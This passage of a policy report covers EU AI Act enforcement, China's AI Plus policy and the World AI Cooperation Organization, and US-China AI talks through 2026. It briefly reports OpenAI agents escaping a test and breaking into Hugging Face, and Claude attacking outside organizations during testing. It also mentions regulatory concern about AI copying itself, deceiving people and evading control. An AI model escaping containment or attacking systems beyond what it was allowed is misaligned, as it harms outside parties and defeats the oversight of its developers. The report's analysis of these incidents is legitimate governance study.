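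Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must find another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules.

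Chatham House describes the Code as highly contested and, because it is non-binding, vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. This criticism is fair, but the duties the Code explains are in the Act, and they bind Meta, which did not sign the Code, as much as the companies that did.

### What European experts expected

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, studied opinion among European specialists as the EU was completing the law. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts without pressing them toward a consensus. Of the 203 people invited in April 2024, 29 answered at least one of the two questionnaires (22 the first and 19 the second). Most were academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers, and only three worked in industry.

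The first questionnaire asked 22 people how AI would affect society within two decades. On a five-point scale for impact, 36 percent (about eight people) chose the top mark, "transformative". On a similar scale for risk, 18 percent (about four people) chose "extreme". The averages were closer, at 4.23 for impact and 3.95 for risk, so the typical respondent expected both to be significant.

Respondents could give similar scores while fearing different things, since some were thinking of harm to society in the near or medium term and others of a long-term threat to human survival. When Ojanen and colleagues asked them to choose up to three of the most prominent risks to democratic societies, 55 percent picked the concentration of power in AI companies and only 23 percent picked the safety and security of advanced systems. On average, the experts also leaned slightly against making frontier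 safety the main focus of international cooperation. The systemic-risk chapter therefore does not seem to rest on a settled European fear of advanced AI, although the panel was small and answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

The experts agreed much more about government. About 81 percent thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. While 86 percent wanted robust global rules by the end of the decade, only 28 percent considered them likely. The experts ranked resources for enforcement above any feature of the law's wording as a way to keep the AI Act from going out of date, and 80 percent opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation.

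### Enforcement, and the part that the EU postponed

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the new powers. The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, which might cost a leading developer more than the fine.

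The office may not have enough people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Meanwhile, the EU delayed much of the older part of the law in an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators fast-tracked it so it would take effect before the original deadline of August 2, and it came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2028. The amendment also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their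 consent. These bans have been in effect since December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The EU therefore postponed the high-risk rules, which treat AI as a product, and went ahead with the systemic-risk duties, which treat it as a danger. One reason is that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. But the high-risk rules also affect a great many European banks, manufacturers and software firms, while the systemic-risk duties affect a small number of developers, most of them American, so a government could prefer this arrangement without being very worried about advanced AI.

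### The case against OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first serious challenge concerns events inside companies' laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three outside organizations during testing. The Digital SME Alliance, Europe's association of small technology firms, complained of official "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

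The AI Office later asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced the requests in Dublin in October and promised "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has officially said only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

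The Act may not cover the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how this exclusion applies. The companies can argue that an internal test is research, and the Commission can answer with its guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its main training run and the developer must manage systemic risk from then on. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

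The law's two assessments conflict here. Product law normally applies when a company sells something, because a product can hardly harm consumers before then. People who fear that developers will lose control of advanced AI also worry about the period before release, when the summer's incidents happened. If the exemption covers internal testing, the systemic-risk chapter will miss some of the harm it seems designed to prevent. A ruling for the Commission would extend EU product law to research by companies in California.

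### The dispute with Washington

US officials object to the AI Act mainly as a burden on American companies. They usually attack it together with the EU's laws on online content and digital markets and with national taxes on digital services, so it is hard to tell how much they object to the AI rules themselves. In February 2025, soon after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules on American technology firms. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. On a visit to Brussels in November, Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminum tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

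The Commission replied that Europe makes its own laws, and in July 2025 a spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. Four months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

American pressure was probably not the main cause of the amendment. More than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July. Chatham House attributes the EU's turn from safety toward competitiveness to industry lobbying, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. If Brussels had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would have relaxed the rules for frontier developers, but it kept the threshold and began enforcement on schedule.

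A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would be a harder test of the EU's resolve. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would worsen already tense relations between the Commission and American AI companies. Europe also depends on those companies' models and on American chips, which gives the United States ways to retaliate that it lacks in most trade disputes.

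### Whether other countries copy the EU

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. The rules can spread because companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make a different product for each market, or because governments model their own laws on the EU's, as many did with its 2016 data protection law.

Supporters of the AI Act hoped for the same result, but Chatham House finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI" and that many likely imitators have turned away from strict regulation or toward deals with the United States and China. The European experts in the Delphi study were divided on whether the EU's rules would spread this way, with an average agreement of 3.16 out of 5.

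So far, other legislatures have been more willing to adopt the EU's categories than its penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is structured much like the EU's law, with duties for "high-impact" uses and separate ones for models trained with very large amounts of computing, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and has no penalties. A Canadian bill with rules for high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025.

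Companies may be a better route for European influence, at least for frontier models. A developer usually sells the same underlying model in every country, so when it tests a model for the AI Office, it also learns something about the version Americans use. But common practice is poor evidence of European influence, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their first frameworks for severe risks in 2023, before the Act was law, and the Code's drafters built on such frameworks. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text.

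### One developer under two laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The closest American comparison is California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, which covers the same companies as the EU's systemic-risk chapter but regulates something different.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
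| Harm that counts | serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main duty | assess and reduce the risks | publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Can the regulator withdraw the model? | yes | no |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

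Suppose a large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells it in Paris and San Francisco. Both laws require it to consider whether the model could help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control. If it follows the EU's Code, it must also assess whether the model could manipulate people on a large scale, for instance by shifting the views of millions of voters. Californian law does not require this assessment because it covers only risks of injuring 50 people or destroying property.

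In California, a developer publishes its framework and the state can penalize it for breaking its own promises, while in the EU it must satisfy the AI Office that the risks are acceptable. The largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be in the European class but not the Californian one.

The developer can meet both sets of duties by carrying out the broader European assessment and publishing the parts that California requires. But neither law obliges its regulator to accept the other's findings, so the AI Office could order the company to withdraw from the EU market a model that it may still sell in California.

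## China's AI Plus policy and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China began regulating AI services before the EU or California did, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Its main AI policy, though, aims to get people and companies to use the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, instructed ministries and provinces to carry out an initiative called "AI Plus". The council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It expects the country to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035.

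The AI Plus initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council did not explain how to measure adoption, so a person who opens a phone's AI assistant once a month might count as a user. Provincial officials still have a reason to act, because their careers depend partly on meeting central targets. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, officials and experts called AI "a key variable" for economic growth, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

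AI Plus emphasizes spreading AI through the economy, as does the view of AI as an ordinary technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to take decades, while the State Council has allowed about five years. Chinese planners either expect AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies or believe the state can make it do so.

Premier Li Qiang presented the foreign half of this policy, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own action plan. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a thirteen-point plan that covers infrastructure, data standards, sustainable development and safety, and treats the UN as the "main channel" for global rules. One point is devoted to safety governance, and most of the others concern building AI, supplying it with data and energy, and helping other countries use it. Li also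 proposed a new international organization for AI, which China and 28 other countries founded a year later.

### What Chinese law requires of providers

China's most important rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination, protect users' personal information and keep output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a process that in practice works much like licensing.

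Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them related to illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

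China therefore checks models before their public release, which the US government does not require. But the checks mainly concern what a model might output, and the Interim Measures do not require testing whether it could escape human control. The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, much like the disputed exclusion in the EU's AI Act.

### Is China building a tool while America chases AGI?

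Many commentators think China and the United States want different things from AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes them as "running very different races", with Chinese companies spreading cheap open-weight models while American laboratories keep theirs closed and pursue AGI. If the Chinese government really saw AI only as a tool, it would have little reason to race for superintelligence or to pay for protection against it.

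The official documents support this claim fairly well. The AI Plus instructions set targets for adoption but none for reaching AGI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. Chinese companies have also given away models that a government expecting a decisive military advantage from AI might have kept secret. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has had nearly a billion downloads, according to figures cited by Chatham House.

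But a country that is somewhat behind in AI has a commercial reason to give models away, whatever it expects AI to become. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that open models can erode the market share and pricing power of American rivals. She adds that they do the same to Chinese companies, because nobody can charge much for something anyone can download. This openness may not last. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights.

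There is also direct evidence of interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read it as "artificial general intelligence". In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues identified 30 Chinese institutions working on at least one route to general AI, such as machine learning, brain-inspired systems or brain-computer interfaces. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by three members of the same team, describes a state-supported program in Wuhan. The program's researchers place AI in factories, shops and public administration so that it can learn from the real world, and regard this as an alternative path to AGI.

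The CSET work shows that Chinese public institutions fund research toward general AI, but not that the top leadership expects the research to succeed soon. The 2022 study defines general AI as the ability to act autonomously in new circumstances, a lower standard than matching people across most intellectual tasks. The Wuhan program suggests that adoption and AGI may not be alternatives, since the researchers hope to reach AGI through adoption.

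Chinese companies are less ambiguous about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it the company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence and predicted that AI would eventually improve itself. By then, Alibaba had committed to spending 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

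Much of the contrast between the countries comes from comparing the Chinese government with American companies. Both governments talk about adoption, economic growth and exports, and the White House promotes the sale of American AI abroad as eagerly as Beijing promotes Chinese models. The leading AI companies in both countries say they want AGI. American companies can devote more computing power to it, but American chip controls have limited what Chinese developers can buy. A government that doubts AGI would be expected to emphasize applications, but so would one that believes in AGI and is short of chips.

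China's AI Plus policy suggests that its leaders want to profit from AI without waiting for AGI. It is only weak evidence that they dismiss advanced AI. They have wanted to lead in AI since at least 2017, when a national plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials also describe AI as a danger. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, warns of risks that are hard to foresee and says AI governance affects the fate of all humanity. The initiative gives development and security equal weight. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to strengthen AI security.

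The more specific warnings come from experts and regulators. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others. The paper, published in *Science* in 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It called for governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Xue signed as a scholar, so the paper does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but he has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance.

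In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the internet regulator's guidance, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the possibility of AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to take control from people. The September 2025 update made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The 2024 standard with the 2,000 test questions also advises providers to watch for systems that can deceive people or copy and modify themselves.

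A speech to foreign delegations could be motivated by a wish to slow American developers, but the framework and the standard are addressed mainly to Chinese companies, so they are probably better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe. Neither requires testing for loss of control. The regulator strictly enforces its rules on political content but has so far handled loss of control mostly through guidance.

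Governments can also mean different things by "human control". According to Chatham House, Beijing opposes a form of AGI in which models train themselves and escape human control, but in practice it understands human control as control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A foreign government can share the fear of a self-improving system without wanting a censor to have the power to shut it down. Negotiators who agree on the phrase "human control" would still have to define it.

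### The founding agreement

On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The next day, Xi presented the organization as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

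The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) analyzes the agreement article by article. The agreement has four purposes: making human-centered AI available to all, expanding cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, closing the gap in access to AI, and addressing AI's risks together. The organization can match countries that need a technology with countries that supply it, help them build capacity, encourage open-source development, and "align and coordinate" national strategies, rules and technical standards. Its tasks also include bringing its work into line with the UN's.

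| Subject | What the agreement provides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | civilian AI only | it has no role in military AI |
| Organs | a Council, which decides, and a Secretariat | the Council must create any other body itself |
| Decisions | consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds | no member has a formal veto |
| Entry into force | three ratifications | it can begin work with very few members |
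| Money | annual dues, approved donations, income from projects | companies may contribute |
| Membership | open to any state, with the Council's approval | Western countries can apply |
| Withdrawal | at least one year's notice | leaving is fairly easy |

The low threshold for entry into force gives early members unusual influence. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras worries that the organization would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 could make a decision. The first countries to ratify will presumably also write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, which later members would inherit.

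China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, in a decision published by the *Beijing Daily*. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China had been the first to ratify and was still working to get the organization running, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Council therefore could not have taken any decisions by then. Russia's government published its acceptance on November 18, Sputnik reported. The action plans and initiatives announced in Shanghai in July, including one on how AI agents should communicate with and trust one another, came from the conference, not the organization.

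### What members gain

Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37, with 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Of those countries, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and its warning of catastrophic harm.

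These countries can expect training, technical cooperation and help finding suppliers. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centers for groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also offered an AI-powered weather warning system. The training is modest, since even if all the places went to the 36 members other than China on SESEC's list, each would get about 28 a year.

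The Chinese models on offer may matter more than the training. Just before the conference, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In August, Chatham House reported that Kimi K3 ranked behind only two Claude models on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI systems, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. A health ministry with good engineers could adapt such a model to a local language and run it on its own servers. The conference was also a trade fair, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) put participants' intended purchases at 20.36 billion yuan, or about $3 billion.

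A country can get much of what the World AI Cooperation Organization offers without joining. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Indian start-ups use Chinese models although India is not a member. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), thinks the organization mostly repackages aid and cooperation that China already provided bilaterally. Membership adds a vote, a regular channel to Chinese agencies and companies, and perhaps some goodwill when Beijing decides who gets a project.

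Membership also places few burdens on a country. When the agreement was signed, Xinhua reported that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. Annual dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which include a special class for the least developed countries. In the signing condition, c is small, and d is close to zero for countries with no lead to lose. The organization may not reduce any severe risk, so p × r × L may also be close to zero, but members receive benefits that the formula leaves out, and even small benefits can be enough to make joining worthwhile.

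Dependence on Chinese suppliers could become a larger problem later. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models and cloud systems may find it expensive to change supplier, and India's World points out that the dependence would extend to standards and regulatory habits. Basu warns that Chinese-made language models may censor certain subjects wherever people use them. But for many governments the alternative is to depend on American suppliers, and in June 2026 the US government briefly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Blablová thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner.

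### Why the richest democracies are absent

None of the 37 countries on SESEC's list belongs to the G7 or the EU. Australia, South Korea, Norway and Switzerland are also not on it. The agreement does not exclude them, but a Chinese official privately told Chatham House that Beijing expects to expand the organization mostly within the Global South.

Magliveras suggests that some states will never join the organization because they already have binding rules of their own, and gives the EU's AI Act as the main example. This can't be the whole explanation, because an organization that imposes no rules would not conflict with the AI Act. Brazil joined while preparing its own AI law, and Vietnam joined five months after its law took effect. Rich democracies also have less to gain, since they can pay for training and computing power themselves and already coordinate through the OECD, whose Global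 Partnership on AI has similar aims.

Distrust of China is probably the more important reason. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing wants to make state control of information an accepted model of AI governance. Members could then promote the model in more influential bodies. Basu expects China to use the organization to agree positions in advance and take them to the UN, where China and Zambia already chair a group on AI capacity building. A government that shares these concerns would hesitate to join, even if the training courses are harmless. The United States rejects new global bodies for AI, whoever leads them.

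Neither wealth nor democracy fully explains which countries joined. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa hold competitive elections and joined. India did not join, although it is a founding member of the BRICS group and has campaigned for wider access to AI. India's World attributes this to worry about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. India and China agree more closely about what AI is for than India and the United States do, but that agreement did not lead India to join.

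Not all the members have adopted China's political views. In May 2026 Basu observed that developing countries had used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's diplomatic program or its proposed organization. The point about the organization is now out of date, because 37 other governments have since signed. But signing required little of them, and five months earlier many of the same governments had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which emphasized voluntary measures and had American approval for doing so.

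### Whether it could carry rules on severe risk

Formally, the organization could work on severe risks. Addressing them is one of its four purposes, the Council can set up specialist bodies, and its voting rule would stop a single member from blocking a decision. Magliveras thinks the organization might produce binding principles without negotiating a new treaty. Unlike most groups of developing countries, it also includes a country with frontier developers.

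The mandate lacks the powers needed to impose a serious limit on frontier AI. None of the provisions Magliveras describes creates inspectors, gives the organization access to laboratories or penalizes members for breaking rules. Covering only civilian AI would also complicate any verification, because a hospital and an army can use the same model. Members could add powers later, but many joined after the host had promised not to constrain them.

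The membership is a deeper problem. Without the United States, a rule on frontier development would bind Chinese companies and very few others. Chinese leaders would risk falling further behind in return for a fairly small reduction in the danger, so they would have little reason to let a two-thirds majority of countries without frontier laboratories impose such a rule. The other members have no strong reason to propose one, since they mainly want to receive Chinese models.

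Open-source cooperation worsens the conflict. A company can withdraw a closed model if it finds a dangerous ability, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An organization concerned about severe risk might therefore ask developers to hold back some open-weight releases, while the World AI Cooperation Organization exists partly to encourage such releases.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is much better suited to access and capacity building, which can include some safety work. Blablová cites studies in which leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. The organization could train officials to test models before buying them, which would be especially useful to a ministry that runs a model on its own servers and has to handle failures itself. Members could also use the Council to agree on a shared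 safety test for public purchasing, which the New Delhi participants did not do, and ask Chinese suppliers to pass it first.

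## The talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, but of the two countries, only China belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization. Any serious limit on such models would therefore need a direct understanding between Washington and Beijing. The two governments have held talks on AI since 2024. They have agreed to keep talking and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious events involving AI. They have also made statements about keeping people in control of certain decisions. None of these steps restricts how companies develop or release models.

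### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met once, in Geneva, on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side.

The Americans wanted to discuss technical matters, such as how each country assessed the risks of its most advanced systems. They also complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegates wanted a broader discussion that included the UN's role and American restrictions on technology exports, which they strongly opposed. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two sides held no further round before Biden left office.

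Beijing sent a diplomat who handles relations with the United States, which suited the discussion it wanted. Such a diplomat can protest about export controls but is poorly placed to compare ways of testing a model. Chinese leaders could have taken the danger seriously and still avoided a purely technical discussion, which would have given the Americans information about Chinese models and left the chip controls as they were.

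The two presidents did agree on a narrower question when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The Lima statement was easy for both countries to accept. Whatever they expected AI to do for their economies, neither wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. Under the signing condition, the burden of compliance and the risk of losing the lead were therefore both close to zero. The statement also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Each military may still use AI to detect missiles or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to act on a machine's warning may have little real control. Neither government offered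 a way to verify the other's compliance.

### The agreement to resume, and a call for a slowdown

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. AI was a small part of the summit, which the White House promoted mainly for its benefits to workers, farmers and industry in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It was a difficult time to discuss AI. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Kratsios had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

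In September, before the leaders met again, Amodei published his call for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) places it among several warnings that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also asked for stricter regulation. Amodei argued that such regulation would need cooperation between the United States and China, but warned that China must not become the dominant AI power.

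Both governments at first rejected the idea, for opposite reasons. Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" designed to help the United States.

Both reactions make sense if the two governments imagined different slowdowns. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies secretly did not, China would catch up, as Trump feared. If both sides actually slowed down, Beijing would have agreed to remain second. Verification would therefore answer Trump's objection but strengthen China's. To win over Beijing, an agreement would probably also have to offer something, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of the most advanced models.

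Amodei's record also made Chinese suspicion understandable. In June he had proposed a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to its adversaries, so the person asking Chinese officials for restraint also wanted to hold their country back.

Both governments soon softened their language. When Xi met Trump in Washington on September 24, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", ChinaTechNews.com reported.

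### Two official accounts of the Washington summit

The officials in charge of trade did the preparatory work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' economic negotiations, first discussed AI in New York shortly before the summit, according to CCTV News, China's state broadcaster. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the discussion took place within the existing trade consultations.

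The Chinese foreign ministry, which had led the delegation to Geneva, now seemed to have a smaller role. In late September it said it was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Beijing Review, 2026). But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on October 8 when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, a ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to the *Beijing Daily*. Trade negotiators have the authority to make deals, which the delegates in Geneva mostly lacked. But they also negotiate over many other things, and a quarrel about tariffs could easily interrupt their work on AI.

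Xi's state visit ended on September 25, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on the dialogue and the channel are three sentences long in both lists and match almost word for word.

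| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
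| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on the name | both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no mention |
| Definition of an incident | none | none |

The difference in status is slight, since both governments referred to the "next" exchange and so counted the New York discussion as an earlier one. The difference in dates could matter more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

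The Chinese list also adds an agreement between the two countries' armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Where "super intelligence" came from

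The American name came from Trump, who said on social media that he disliked the word "AI" and then proposed the new term at the UN. The administration now uses it for existing chatbots and image generators as well as for machines that surpass humans.

Branding is the simplest explanation for the name. If it reflected a new belief about how powerful AI had become, the administration would probably have changed its policy too, but the policy stayed the same. Trump had just ridiculed the idea that AI threatens human survival. After the summit, Kratsios supported "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Kratsios had taken the same position in New Delhi, without the term "super intelligence". The name does also fit Trump's view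 of AI as a prize, because it makes the prize sound bigger.

The Chinese government published its list in English too, so translation does not explain why it avoided the term. Chinese editors could also use the term in Chinese when they wanted to. In Xinhua's report on the leaders' November meeting, republished by Guangming Online, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi talks about "artificial intelligence".

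Xi therefore probably did not accept the new name in any practical sense. He may have agreed out of politeness, or agreed only that the Americans could call it what they liked. Chinese officials had reasons to keep the old term. Their laws and their new international organization use it, and *chaoji zhineng*, the literal Chinese translation of "super intelligence", already suggests a machine that surpasses humanity. The American term was also associated with Trump's claim that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and Beijing may not have wanted to endorse a race.

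The two names do little harm while both governments are discussing AI in general, but they would cause serious trouble in a treaty that left "superintelligence" undefined. A ban on developing it would stop a few research projects if the word had its older meaning, but would shut down the whole industry if it had the new American one.

### The incident channel

In September the governments agreed to create the channel but left its design for later. At the New York talks, the Americans had proposed a system of alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. In a November 10 speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct line for serious incidents, which would help them avoid misunderstandings.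 A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the same gaps in an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The negotiators had run short of time in September, it wrote, and planned to take up the details in November. It said they needed to settle which behavior by a model counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. It argued that later coordination would be impossible without a common definition of "major risk".

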